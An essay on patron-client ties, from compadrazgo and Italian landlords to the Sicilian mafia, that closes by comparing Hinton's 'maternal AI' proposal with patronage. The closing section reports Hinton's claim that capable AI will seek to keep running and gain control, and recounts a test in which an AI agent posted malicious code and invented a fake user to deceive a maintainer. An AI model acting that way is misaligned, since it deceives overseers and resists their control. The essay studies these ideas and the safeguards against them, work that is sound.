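In Catholic Latin America and southern Europe, parents can turn a useful acquaintance into something close to a relative by asking him to be godfather at a child's baptism. The ceremony ties him to the parents as well as to the child. In Spanish, parent and godfather then call each other *compadre* ("co-father"), and their bond is called *compadrazgo*. The custom also exists in the Philippines, and *Contributions to the Study of Kinship and Compadrazgo in Latin America* reviews a book on ritual kinship there alongside studies from Panama and Mexico.

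Baptism is only one occasion for creating ritual kinship. In some places people ask a sponsor to attend the blessing of a house, an animal or a new tractor, mainly as a pretext for creating or strengthening the tie. Rural Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, had 31 types of this kinship, known as compadrazgo. A wedding there could have separate sponsors for the rings, the rosary, the bouquet and the cake.

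Poor parents choosing a godfather may ask a neighbor as poor as they are, or a landlord, a merchant or a lawyer. A rich man who accepts takes on some duty to the family, and he may find it awkward to refuse them help. But the ceremony may well bind the parents more than him, since he can be godfather to dozens of children without much trouble, and in return their parents may find it harder to cheat him or vote against him.

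It did not preserve the patron's help at San Ricardo or the leading family's ties to its neighbors in the Slovenian village of Tomaj. In both places, the two sides exchanged less as they needed each other less.

In *The Dyadic Contract* (1961), the anthropologist George Foster observed that a villager in Tzintzuntzan, a pottery-making village in the Mexican state of Michoacán, has more relatives, compadres and neighbors than he could ever help. The villager picks some of them and keeps each relationship going by trading favors. Foster called such a relationship a dyadic contract, an unwritten agreement between two people that no law enforces. The partners take care never to settle their accounts exactly, because being even would leave them no reason to continue.

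In a second article in 1963, Foster extended this to contracts between villagers and more powerful outsiders, such as officials and prosperous townspeople. He included saints among these patrons, since a villager might promise one of them a candle in return for a cure. In his account, godparenthood gives a poor man a way to approach a rich one, but only continued exchange maintains the relationship. A poor man with nothing left to offer may lose his patron, even though the two remain compadres.

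Foster's account of two-person contracts leaves out the rest of the village. In some Mesoamerican communities, compadrazgo rivals blood and marriage as a way of organizing social life. A man who neglects a compadre there presumably has to answer to many others who take the bond seriously. This gives the client more protection, but that protection comes from the patron's concern for his reputation and doesn't require him to feel anything for the client.

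In the Philippines, a person who receives a great favor that he could not have bought owes *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude. Nobody can measure the debt or say when he has paid it. He returns what he can in service and loyalty, often for years, and others will call him shameless if he doesn't. A tenant whose child survived because the landlord paid for a doctor may feel this debt for life. The landlord owes a similar debt only if he believes that the tenant has given him something just as valuable, and a landlord who thinks of himself as the giver will seldom believe that.

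Actual kinship may restrain patrons more. *Women, land, and labor* describes a rice-farming village in West Sumatra where most patron-client ties are between women related through the female line. Elite women and their poorer kin exchange land and labor under mutual obligations, which help prevent wage labor from becoming dominant. A landowner without such relatives would be freer to hire day laborers. But both sides benefit from the arrangement, so it does not show what an elite woman would do for relatives whose labor she no longer needed.

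### Core and fair-weather followers

James Scott divided a patron's followers by their reasons for staying. Core followers feel affection for him, and many are relatives or have been with him for a long time. They tend to remain loyal when he loses money or office. Fair-weather followers stay for the benefits and leave when these run out or somebody else offers more.

Scott's distinction concerns clients' loyalty to the patron, but a hungry client depends on the patron's loyalty to him. The two kinds of loyalty probably go together to some extent. Suppose the harvest fails, 150 families are each 15 baskets short, and the landlord has 600 baskets to spare. He can feed 40 families, and he will most likely start with his core clients. He may be sincerely fond of everyone he helps, but the other 110 families still go hungry. A landlord can know a few dozen families well, but his affection is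 unlikely to guarantee help for a whole estate.

Scott also thought that patrons and clients in Southeast Asia had become more calculating as markets spread and colonial states grew stronger. Their ties were shorter, covered fewer parts of life, and rested less on affection and more on material return. Patrons relied more on resources from outside the village, such as a government post. Patron-client ties in the Italian village of Pertosa changed in much the same way after the Second World War.

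It is less clear that patrons used to care more. Much of the evidence for the warmth of the older ties comes from people looking back from harder times. Popkin suspected that dutiful sons stayed because they had nowhere else to go, and the same suspicion applies to devoted tenants, since a tenant with no other landlord to turn to has good reason to speak well of the one he has.

### What clients say about these ties

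The meta-analysis of ethnographic studies cited in the opening discussion of definitions gives the broadest picture of how clients experience these relationships. Its researchers started with about 300 works and kept 40 that dealt with ordinary citizens, covered exchanges involving some political support and, with a few exceptions, described the client's point of view. These studies were spread fairly evenly across Latin America, Asia and Africa and described 60 separate exchanges.

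For each exchange, coders recorded what the two sides gave, how often they met, how unequal they were, whether they dealt with each other outside politics, whether the relationship was affectionate or purely practical, and any threats. A statistical procedure then grouped similar exchanges. It produced three large groups of 14 to 18 exchanges each and two small groups of three each.

| Type | What the client gets | What the client gives | The relationship |
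|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Money | A vote | Infrequent and without affection |
| Relational | Employment and help in trouble | A vote | Frequent, affectionate and unequal |
| Collective | Local infrastructure | Votes | Through a broker who shares the group's interests |
| Traditional | Protection and help in trouble | Labor and loyalty | Frequent, personal and unequal, with threats of violence |
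| Modern coercive | Mainly government services | Political support | Impersonal, with threats to withdraw benefits |

Affection and inequality tended to occur together. The researchers suggest that a client who receives something valuable, such as help in a crisis, has little besides political support to give in return, so he accepts a lower position as part of the exchange. In the affectionate type of relationship, the broker's political interests were neither clearly aligned with the client's nor clearly opposed to them, so a broker can evidently feel affection for a client without sharing his interests.

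The three traditional exchanges, which most resemble the landlord-tenant relationships in the older literature, also involved threats of violence. They came mostly from studies of the 1970s, and the relational exchanges were more recent. This is some evidence against the idea that affection disappears as societies modernize, although there were only three traditional cases and the researchers did not intend their sample to be representative.

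The coders also rated how much freedom of action each client seemed to have and how good a deal he got, both on a scale from 0 to 4. Clients in the more unequal relationships had less freedom and fewer alternatives, but their deals were not noticeably worse. Clients in the collective type did particularly well. Within each type, clients with more freedom got better deals. These ratings were the coders' impressions from reading other people's fieldwork, and the coders agreed on them less than on most other items.

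The result fits poorly with the model by Pellicer and colleagues, in which clients who accept inequality as fair get less from their patrons because they are easier to win over. A possible explanation from the meta-analysis is that a patron in a close relationship can trust the client to return a favor, so he can risk offering something more valuable than cash. Closeness would then benefit the patron, and he could want it without feeling any affection.

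The relational type draws partly on Javier Auyero's fieldwork in a shantytown on the edge of Buenos Aires in the 1990s. *The Logic of Clientelism in Argentina* (2000) describes Peronist party brokers who obtained food and medicine for their neighbors, largely from public programs. Each broker had an inner circle of people who saw her often and a larger outer circle who came only occasionally. Those in the inner circle spoke of friendship and gratitude, and went to rallies partly to thank her. The brokers described their work as service to the poor, and some seem to have believed it. But they also controlled access to the food and medicine, and their standing in the party depended on bringing people to rallies.

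*Clientelism, Elections, and the Dialectic of Numerical People in Northeast Brazil* (2018) reports that rural people in Piauí distinguish degrading vote buying from honorable exchanges with politicians. In the community described in *Political Clientelism in Mexico*, clients and brokers have no special word for what they do, and it blends in with the other ways neighbors help one another. So clients value personal warmth and decent treatment, but their accounts are much weaker evidence of what the broker feels.

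### Asking for help as a test

Nichter argues in the introduction to *Votes for Survival* (2018) that poor citizens do much to sustain relational clientelism because they need someone to turn to when they fall ill or the rains fail. They publicly declare their support for a politician, which makes them more credible as supporters, and they ask him for help, which shows them whether he is reliable.

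In *Requesting Benefits*, a chapter of the same book, Nichter (2018) finds that most people who received handouts in rural northeast Brazil had asked for them. They mostly asked for necessities such as water and medicine, and requests rose sharply in times of trouble. People who asked were more likely to get help, in election years and between them, especially if they had declared their support. People whom a politician refused often thought badly of him and said they would not vote for him.

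A politician who wants votes therefore has good reason to help even if he cares nothing for the person asking. The survey may exaggerate the penalty for refusing, though, because politicians favor declared supporters, and many of the people they turn down may never have intended to vote for them. Clients also do not always punish unreliable patrons. Low-income voters in one town in the interior of Bahia, another northeastern state, said they wanted reliable patrons but still supported unreliable ones.

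### Can a generous patron survive competition?

Even if some patrons do care, competition might gradually remove them. The argument has four steps.

1. Help given out of affection or duty costs the patron more than he gets back.
2. Patrons who give less therefore keep more.
3. Those who keep more buy out or displace the others.
4. Over time, the patrons who are left are the ones who give least.

The first step is nearly true by definition. If the patron got back at least as much as he gave, a selfish patron would help too, and affection wouldn't be needed to explain it. The second step follows as long as the stingy patron doesn't waste what he saves. The argument depends largely on the third step, which may work quite slowly.

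Suppose a landlord earns 50 baskets a year from each plot, a new plot costs 500, and he spends half his income on land. His estate grows by 5 percent a year. A neighbor who does the same but gives each tenant an average of 6 baskets a year in relief keeps 44 per plot, and his estate grows by 4.4 percent. After fifty years, the stingy landlord's estate is about a third larger than it would have been if he had been as generous as his neighbor. This is a real advantage, but both men are still landlords and much richer than when they started.

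Debt can speed this up considerably. Tenants tend to need relief all at once, in a year when the landlord's own rents are low, and if he has borrowed heavily, a single drought may force him to sell to a harsher landlord. Landlords who own their estates outright can be more generous. So can a patron who faces little competition, although he also has less to fear if he gives nothing.

Patrons who compete for clients may also benefit from being generous. A patron known for helping in bad years attracts more followers and can expect more loyal service. Because he deals with the same people for decades, he has time to recover what he spent. This only works where clients can choose their patron, which tenants in Central Luzon could no longer do by the 1930s.

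Reputation and repeated dealing explain how patrons who help their clients can survive, but that doesn't quite explain how patrons who care about them can. A patron who only wants to look caring can help when people are likely to hear of it and keep his rice the rest of the time. A patron who really cares also helps when nobody is watching, giving away rice that the other would keep. He comes out ahead only if clients can eventually tell the two apart, perhaps because they hear years later about something he did quietly.

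San Ricardo changed because the general's son inherited the estate and chose to run it differently, not because a stingier rival drove the general out. Affection is personal, so when a patron dies, a family may have to start again with an heir who grew up elsewhere and hardly knows them.

### Does affection outlast the patron's interest?

The most convincing evidence would be help that a patron secretly gave to a client he clearly no longer needed, such as food for a worker who had gone blind.

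There is very little evidence of stronger parties protecting weaker ones when they had nothing to gain from it. Southern planters in the United States sometimes looked after old workers, but younger workers could see this and might have left if the planters had treated the old workers badly. The best example so far is probably the plantation operators who reportedly kept their workers after buying cotton machines, though they may still have needed those workers for weeding.

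In the cistern trial, few people got help from politicians out of office. Those politicians no longer had favors to trade, but they also had much less to give. A fair test of whether affection or duty sustains help would follow people who kept their wealth and lost only their practical reason to share it. Manolo Tinio's case comes close, since he kept up his father's rice loans for a few years when tenants had become easy to replace.

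## Protectors who benefit from the danger

Clients get fed whether their patron helps out of affection or because he needs them, but some researchers who studied patronage in Italy came to doubt that patrons provided even this much help. They described landlords who took credit for help they had hardly given, politicians who benefited from the obstacles they helped people get past, and violent men who sold protection from dangers they had partly created.

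### Landlords in an Umbrian hill town

The anthropologist Sydel Silverman first came to Monte Castello di Vibio, a small hill town in Umbria, in September 1960. According to Melania Bolletta's article in Umbria Contemporanea (2025), sharecroppers still worked about two-thirds of the municipality's land that year, but only a third of its farmland by 1970. They farmed under *mezzadria*, a centuries-old contract that split the crop evenly between landlord and peasant.

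Silverman's 1965 article *Patronage and Community-Nation Relationships in Central Italy* describes the landlord as the peasant's link to the nation. The landlord lent money, recommended people to officials and helped those in trouble with the law. The peasant repaid him with choice produce, work in his house, honest dealing and public praise, but after a delay, so that it would not look like payment. Silverman called him a mediator, meaning someone who provides a link that both sides badly need and nobody else can provide. Landlords lost this position as parties, unions and public offices gave peasants other ways to reach the state. Schmidt, Guasti and colleagues reprinted the article in *Friends, Followers, and Factions* among studies of brokers, which makes sense because much of what a landlord got for his peasants came from others.

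Silverman was more skeptical in *Patronage as Myth*, a chapter in Gellner and Waterbury's *Patrons and Clients in Mediterranean Societies* (1977). She distinguished what people said about patronage from what landlords and peasants actually exchanged, and argued that landlords helped much less than people claimed. A landlord known as a protector gained authority from his reputation, even if he provided little help.

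An Italian landlord could easily exaggerate his generosity by taking credit for help he was legally required to give. Under Italy's Civil Code of 1942, if a poor harvest left a sharecropping family without enough to eat, the landlord had to supply food without interest and recover the cost from later crops. General Tinio had earned his good name at San Ricardo, in the Philippines, with nearly the same loan, but there it was a favor.

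Silverman's book on the town, *Three Bells of Civilization* (1975), is about the local ideal of *civiltà*, roughly "civilized living," which included showing an interest in other social classes. According to Bolletta, its central argument is that particular groups repeatedly reshaped this ideal to suit their interests. A landowner could therefore also treat his concern for the peasants as proof of his own refinement.

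It is hard to say how much landlords really gave, because Silverman arrived when the system was already in decline. She also admitted to carefully keeping gossip and jokes out of her 1963 dissertation to make it seem more scientific. That is a pity, because peasants were most likely to say in gossip which landlords kept their promises.

Buonanno and Plevani (2025) provide a rough check using data from 720 farming zones across Italy. Before the First World War, areas with more sharecroppers were politically similar to others. After the war, they had more strikes, suffered more Fascist violence and leaned left for decades. This suggests the sharecroppers did not feel well protected. But votes and strikes don't reveal how landlords acted in bad years, and the sharecroppers may have been angry because their landlords had stopped helping them.

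### Three counterfeits

Besides exaggerating, a patron can make his protection seem greater than it is by blocking other sources of help or by creating the danger himself. Suppose a family needs 40 baskets of grain to get through the year. In every row of the table, the patron gives the family 20 baskets and the family ends up with 40.

| What lies behind the gift | What the family would have had without his involvement | What he really adds |
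|---|---|---|
| The crop failed and nobody else would help | 20 | 20 |
| He exaggerates: any landlord would have owed them 10 of the 20 | 30 | 10 |
| He blocks: he had closed a public granary that would have given them 20 | 40 | 0 |
| He creates the danger: his men had stolen 20 from them | 40 | 0 |

The family may be unable to tell these cases apart. If the patron has closed the granary or sent the thieves, they are right to fear losing his help, because without it they would have only 20 baskets. They would be just as grateful and afraid if he were really protecting them.

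The answer also depends on the alternative we compare the patron with. In the earlier example of a half share, the landlord took 25 baskets of a bad harvest and then had to lend the family 15. If he had charged no rent, they would not have needed the loan. He could reply that there would have been no harvest without his land, but tenants who had cleared that land themselves might reject that argument.

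Newman describes a similar deadlock among theorists. Followers of the sociologist Émile Durkheim emphasize how patronage holds a society together and consider it mutually beneficial, while Marxists consider it exploitation. Newman doubts that evidence alone can settle the matter. The two sides seem to disagree partly because they are making different comparisons. A peasant may be better off with a landlord than without one in his own society, but worse off than he would be in a society without landlords.

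### Jobs and paperwork

Golden (2000) argues in *Political Patronage, Bureaucracy and Corruption in Postwar Italy* that the country's public services were so bad, despite its prosperity, because members of parliament benefited from the situation. She builds on a model that the political scientists Morris Fiorina and Roger Noll developed for the United States. When public offices are slow and complicated, voters need help dealing with them, and they reelect the politicians who are good at providing it.

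Voters can dislike this system and still keep it going. Suppose a legislature has 101 seats, one per district, and needs 51 votes to pass a reform that would simplify the bureaucracy. The reform would be worth 10 to each district, while an experienced fixer is worth 2. If only one district elects a reformer, it loses its fixer and gets no reform. Its choice decides the outcome only if exactly 50 other districts elect reformers, so it will probably keep the fixer.

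Italians voted for party lists, but until the 1990s they could also name up to three or four candidates on the list, so politicians needed personal followings. Ministries helped by sending telegrams to a district that announced each new public works project and named the legislator responsible. But several politicians could claim credit for the same road, while someone who got a job through a personal recommendation knew whom to thank. Golden describes how local party machines got around civil service rules to give public jobs to their supporters, especially in the south, where many people had little hope of other work.

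In the 1970s voters used only about a third of the preference votes available to them, so many of them may not have been rewarding a particular politician. It is also hard to tell how far politicians kept the bureaucracy bad on purpose. Golden thinks they deliberately designed the patronage system to get reelected. But a politician who leaves a bad office alone gains the same advantage, and he may believe he is helping the people who line up to see him.

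Judith Chubb's *Patronage, Power and Poverty in Southern Italy* (1983) compares Naples with Palermo, the capital of Sicily, where the Christian Democrats ran a particularly durable political machine. Chubb argued that the machine's strength came less from having plenty to give than from managing scarcity. A party with 100 jobs for 1,000 applicants can keep most of them loyal as long as they hope to be next, but if it found work for all of them, they would have less reason to stay loyal. City hall also issued licenses and could choose whose violations to overlook, so even a shopkeeper who didn't want a public job needed a friend there.

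Palermo's growth may have made this worse. From the 1950s to the 1970s, a building boom known as the "Sack of Palermo" covered the citrus-growing plain around the city. According to Scalia (2023), the boom destroyed farming, led industry to decline and choked trade, which resulted in an economic policy built on patronage. People who might have made a living on their own then needed the party more. That does not prove anyone planned it, since the buildings themselves were very profitable. There is stronger evidence of deliberate blocking by Southern planters in the United States, whose representatives fought to keep farm workers out of Social Security.

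### Protection for sale in Sicily

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta treats the mafia as a business that sells protection. He begins with a cattle breeder who said that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so they paid a third man to guarantee the sale. Where the courts are unreliable, such a guarantee can be worth the money. Gambetta therefore thinks many of the mafia's customers get something they want, and he rejects the view that mafiosi only extort.

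However, the guarantor would lose business if breeders and butchers learned to trust each other, so, as Gambetta points out, he has an interest in keeping some distrust alive. Suppose a breeder loses an average of 10 out of every 100 lire to cheats. He would pay up to 10 for a guarantee. If the guarantor makes sure that unprotected breeders lose 20, he can charge 15. It is then sensible for the breeder to pay, because he saves 5, but he is still 5 worse off than before the guarantor interfered.

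The anthropologist Peter Schneider saw this kind of peacemaking in western Sicily in the mid-1960s, when he attended five banquets over several months to celebrate the end of a quarrel between some butchers and a meat wholesaler (Jane Schneider, *Mafia Emergence*, 2016). The leaders of the local mafia groups organized the banquets, cooked the food and supplied the wine. The peace was probably worth having. But all the butchers were mafia associates, so if the wholesaler had been afraid of them, men like his hosts were part of the reason.

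In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly distinguished a racketeer, who produces both the danger and the protection against it, from a legitimate protector, who has little control over the danger. By this standard, General Tinio protected his tenants from drought. It is less clear that he protected them from debt, since he took half their crop and profited from the low price at which they repaid his cash loans.

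### Clients who ask for a superior

Silverman and Gambetta mostly look at what the protector does, while Newman starts with the client. He draws on Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who studied why people consent to being ruled, and argues that clientelism works through what he calls "soliciting subordination." Clients offer a powerful person their support and say they are doing so because he plans to help them, though he may never have planned to. If he wants their support, he then has a reason to provide that help.

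A tenant might tell a stingy landlord that everyone knows how well he looks after his people in a dry year. The tenant can't openly oppose the landlord's wishes, so he presents his own wish as the landlord's. Such praise may help explain the gap Silverman found between claims of patronage and actual help. Clients have their own reason to exaggerate a patron's kindness, because a man with a reputation for generosity may feel he has to live up to it.

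Newman calls such requests for a patron a form of false consciousness because they serve the patron's interests and not necessarily the client's, though he accepts that asking can be a completely rational way to survive. But a client with no better choice may fully understand what he is giving up, in which case it is odd to call his consciousness false. Newman's argument is more convincing if it is about the combined effect of many requests, which help maintain the inequality that forces clients to ask, even though each client may be right to do so.

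### Dependence on a kind patron

Even a patron who exaggerates nothing, blocks nothing and creates no danger may wrong his clients. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in his choices at will, even if that power is never used. Pettit calls this condition domination. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master can stop being kind at any time. The slave may escape punishment through charm or luck, but he has to keep watching the master's mood.

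Shore's *Patronage and Bureaucracy in Complex Societies* gives a modern example from fieldwork at an Italian university in the 1980s. A new law prevented foreign-language teachers from renewing their contracts after six years, and some of them asked their dean for help. He already knew that their department head was using them for work outside their contracts, but he got them to say so and then telephoned her. She told them that they kept their jobs only as long as they pleased her and that she would lie if they took legal action. Within a few months most of them had resigned or lost their jobs, and the faculty had no English classes that year. In Pettit's terms, she had dominated them even during the years when she left them alone.

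Shore also found that professors were usually the ones who called these relationships friendships. A junior lecturer who owed his post to a professor's influence stayed in the professor's debt indefinitely. He also could not expose the system without admitting how he got his own job.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue, against Pettit, that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They could say that General Tinio's tenants had little to fear from his power to stop lending if he was almost certain to continue. But Pettit could reply that this power passed to Manolo when the general died. The tenants had done nothing differently, and they had no more say over the son than over the father.

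The political philosopher Robert Goodin is less opposed to dependence as such. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that it invites exploitation when four conditions hold together:

1. One party has much more power than the other.
2. The weaker party needs what the stronger one provides to protect his vital interests.
3. He cannot get it anywhere else.
4. The stronger party can give or withhold it as he likes.

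According to Goodin, removing any one of these conditions should be enough to keep a dependent person safe, even if the other party remains far more powerful. A cistern makes a family less dependent on the mayor, and a rival patron gives a client somewhere else to go. Italy's Civil Code addressed the fourth condition by requiring landlords to provide food after a bad harvest. Such a right is weaker in practice if the landlord can evict anyone who claims it, as tenants in Central Luzon learned when they insisted on their rights under the Rice Share Tenancy Act.

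### Why a client might accept anyway

A defender of patronage can grant most of this and still ask what the client should do instead. Newman describes peasants in nineteenth-century Bengal who often suffered extortion by revenue collectors and village strongmen. Many signed their land over to a powerful local notable, who was harder to extort. He paid the revenue for them and leased the land back. The peasants gave up a good deal, but refusing the arrangement on principle would not have stopped the extortion.

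The defense is strongest when the danger comes from someone other than the patron, as it did there. It also applies, though less comfortably, when the patron creates the danger. A family cannot reopen a granary by refusing grain from the man who closed it, and a breeder who refuses to pay a mafioso may lose his cattle. The argument then justifies the client's choice but not the patron's conduct. People accept such a patron's protection, or even ask for it, because they have nothing better, which does not show that he deserves their thanks.

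Reformers face a similar problem. If they remove a bad patron before anything replaces him, his clients may go hungry, much as the moradores in Brazil lost their homes after a law gave them new rights. But if reformers wait, the clients may become more dependent. Once Bengali peasants had given up their land rights, it was presumably harder for their children to do without a landlord.

### How to tell the difference

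An observer can check whether a patron exaggerates his help by comparing his account books with what the contract and the law required, and counting only what he gave beyond that. The observer can also talk to the families the patron turned away, who have less reason to flatter him.

It is easiest to tell whether a protector is blocking other sources of help when a new one appears. A landlord who helps an old tenant apply for a pension gives up some of his hold over the tenant, which is good evidence that he wants the tenant to be safe. If he evicts tenants who apply, or backs politicians who want to abolish the pension, he is protecting his own position, but merely failing to campaign for pensions proves little.

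It is hard to show that a patron creates the danger he protects his clients from. Comparing his clients with their unprotected neighbors is misleading, because he may be the reason the neighbors get robbed. It is better to compare the area with similar places where he has no influence, though any difference may arise because protectors do more business where life was already dangerous. If thieves mainly rob people who have just stopped paying him, he is probably responsible. A fall in robberies while he is in prison also suggests that he was causing them. If robberies rise, he may have been keeping order, or his rivals may be fighting over his territory.

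General Tinio does fairly well on these tests. After the loans stopped, his former tenants ate less and borrowed at higher rates, so his lending had helped them. He did not cause the droughts, though his share of the crop left the tenants less to store against them. It is harder to guess what he would have done if a cheap public lender had opened in Talavera and his tenants had stopped needing his rice.

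## Proposals for AI that cares for humans as a parent does

A landlord who can easily replace his tenants and has nothing to fear from them may still feed them in a bad year if he cares about them. Some AI researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, and doubt that people could control it. They think everyone may eventually have to rely on such AI caring about them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby.

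Hinton's proposal would leave people much like clients who have only their patron's affection to protect them, though he doesn't discuss patronage himself. There is little evidence that human patrons help their clients out of affection alone.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, a later version of a story from that same month, quotes him as saying "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." In October 2026 he returned to it at a science festival in Tenerife and in the Vienna Gödel Lecture, which TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026) announced under the title "Is AI Like us and will it like us?" The argument has four premises:

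1. People cannot keep a superintelligent AI subordinate forever.
2. The one known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
3. Developers can give AI something that works like a mother's care.
4. An AI that cares about people will not want to remove its own care.

The mother and baby show only that such a relationship is possible. If developers could build lasting care into a machine, it wouldn't matter whether nature had an example. Balogh (2026) reports that when someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether that work had begun, he answered "Not really." Balogh's paper, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, describes an attempt to begin it.

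### Could people stay in charge?

According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton argued at Ai4 that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would fail. He reasons that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more control. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reports that he expects a smart AI to develop the aims of staying on and gaining control "very quickly." A much smarter AI could then manage people the way an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering sweets.

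Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a recent example at a lecture with Hinton in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how the UK AI Security Institute set a challenge for an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent posted malicious code on a public site, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable. This shows that an AI agent can treat human oversight as an obstacle, but not that oversight must fail, since people found out.

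Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Hinton in August 2025 with a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. The system could act only to complete objectives that people gave it, within fixed guardrails that would include submission to humans and empathy. LeCun's AI would have some of the care Hinton wants, but people would still direct it.

The main disagreement is about whether guardrails can work. A system that considers only actions within its guardrails has no reason to look for a way around them. But its designers must describe those limits correctly in advance, including for situations the system may understand better than they do. Hinton doesn't seem to want to rely on care alone either. He joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

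### What a baby controls

A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has almost no say in larger decisions, such as where the family lives or whether she takes a job. So even if AI cared for people as a mother does, they would have more protection than authority. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

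Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton could answer this objection by speaking of parents instead of mothers. Boran also argues that a few companies with their own incentives build these systems, and that the image of a selfless mother draws attention away from who should hold them accountable. This objection is harder to answer, and Hinton himself has said that short-term profit drives the companies' research. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother," but in patronage relationships, clients suffered a good deal under patrons they could not leave.

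The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, objects that maternal care depends on hormones and brain mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a wider dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a prediction tool. People who only want protection may not need to settle this, since a machine that reliably protected them would do so whether or not it felt anything. But a machine that had merely learned to look caring could stop when its incentives changed, much as a patron who helps for his reputation stops when nobody is watching.

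### Mothers who abandon their babies

In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, especially how much help she can expect from the father, relatives and others. Many mothers gave up their infants where help was scarce. European parents left huge numbers of babies at foundling homes in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a great many of those babies died there.

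Hrdy also describes poor women in nineteenth-century France who stayed with their newborns for about a week after the birth. They were no richer than before, but the closeness made them more committed, and they abandoned their babies much less often. Similarly, General Tinio visited his tenants at home and kept lending to them, whereas his son left the estate largely to overseers.

Hinton could reply that designers should copy a mother's devotion without making it depend on her circumstances. Mothers abandoned babies because they were poor and alone, or had other children to feed, and a superintelligence might never face such a choice. But then mothers are no longer an existing example of what he proposes. They show that a strong party can care deeply about a weak one, though not that such care survives when it requires great sacrifice.

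### Building care in a small simulated world

In connection with the Gödel Lecture, Hinton suggested that developers start by putting as much effort into making AI kind as into making it intelligent, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026). He wants them to choose training data carefully and show a model bad behavior only after it has learned enough about good behavior to recognize the difference. Companies now train models on everything, he said, and then correct them with human feedback, which he compared to painting over a rusty car.

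Balogh, a researcher in Hungary, reasons that a machine must learn care before it can act as a mother. In Balogh's experiment, a teacher network called the mother trains a learner called the child and then leaves. The child acts in a small simulated world where people sometimes ask for water, which may be clean or poisoned. It has two steps to answer each request. At each step it can give someone water, replace the water, or work on its own task for a reward. Bringing clean water to the person who asked earns it a reward of 3, as thanks.

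Balogh first proves that a learner whose goal and information leave out what happens to other people will behave identically whether an outcome harms or helps them. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. In this design it comes from three parts:

- **A fixed list of harms.** A person grades the outcomes in advance: 0 for poisoning someone, 0.2 for leaving a request unanswered, and 1 for anything harmless.
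- **A learned measure.** For each possible action, a network estimates the worst grade that could follow if the learner acts as well as possible from then on.
- **A veto.** Before the learner compares rewards, the veto removes every action that scores below 0.5. If no action reaches 0.5, only the highest-scoring ones remain.

The measure has to include later harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the learner spends the first on its own task, nobody suffers at that moment, but the one step left is not enough to replace the water and then serve it. This action scores 0.2, so the veto removes it and the learner has to replace the water at once. A landlord also ignores later harm if he never refuses a hungry tenant but sells all his rice before the hungry months.

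### Why a weighting can fail where a veto holds

A simpler design would let the learner do harm but subtract a penalty *c* from the value of a harmful action. Ignoring a request would then bring *r* − *c*, where *r* is the reward for the learner's own task, while serving the request would bring 3. Ignoring it would therefore have the higher value whenever *r* > 3 + *c*. A larger penalty raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. The designer could instead multiply the value of harmful actions by a small fraction, but a large enough reward would still make harm the higher-valued choice.

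| How the design treats a harmful action | Reward that makes harm pay |
|---|---|
| Subtracts 10 | More than 13 for the learner's own task |
| Subtracts 1,000 | More than 1,003 for the learner's own task |
| Halves its value | A single bonus of more than about 36 |
| Cuts its value to a millionth | A single bonus of more than about 34 million |
| Vetoes it | None |

A veto works for any reward because the learner never compares a forbidden action with a permitted one. If the designer knows that every action's value to the learner lies between −*M* and *M*, a penalty above 2*M* also works. The penalty can fail if rewards grow beyond what the designer expected.

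Human affection can work like a weighting. In the earlier example, a landlord would lose 12 baskets by giving a family 30, so he helped if he valued each basket they received at 0.4 of a basket or more. If famine triples the price of rice, those 30 baskets are worth as much as 90 at the ordinary price, and he loses 72 by giving them away, so he now has to value each basket they receive at 2.4 or more. His affection hasn't changed, but it is no longer enough in the year when the family needs it most. A strict sense of duty works more like a veto, because a landlord who thinks he must not let a tenant starve gives the rice without considering its price.

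Balogh's veto is in some ways closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's love, because the learner's goal need not include helping anyone. The learner pursues its own reward among the actions the veto allows.

### What the experiment found

Later learning might erase what the teacher taught, so Balogh also tested whether the judgments would last. In a second simulated world, the learner could draft a reply privately before saying it, and one word harmed people if spoken aloud. Balogh then trained the networks on a further task chosen to make them represent the harmful and harmless words similarly. A protective rule accepted each proposed change to a network only if the network could still make every required judgment by a safe margin. Otherwise, the rule tried a smaller change or rejected the change completely. In one run, it completely rejected 72 of 120 changes.

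Without this rule, the further training damaged all three networks. Two ended up forbidding every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. With the rule, the networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes across both worlds. In 54 of the water episodes, some harm was already unavoidable, and the learner chose the lesser harm.

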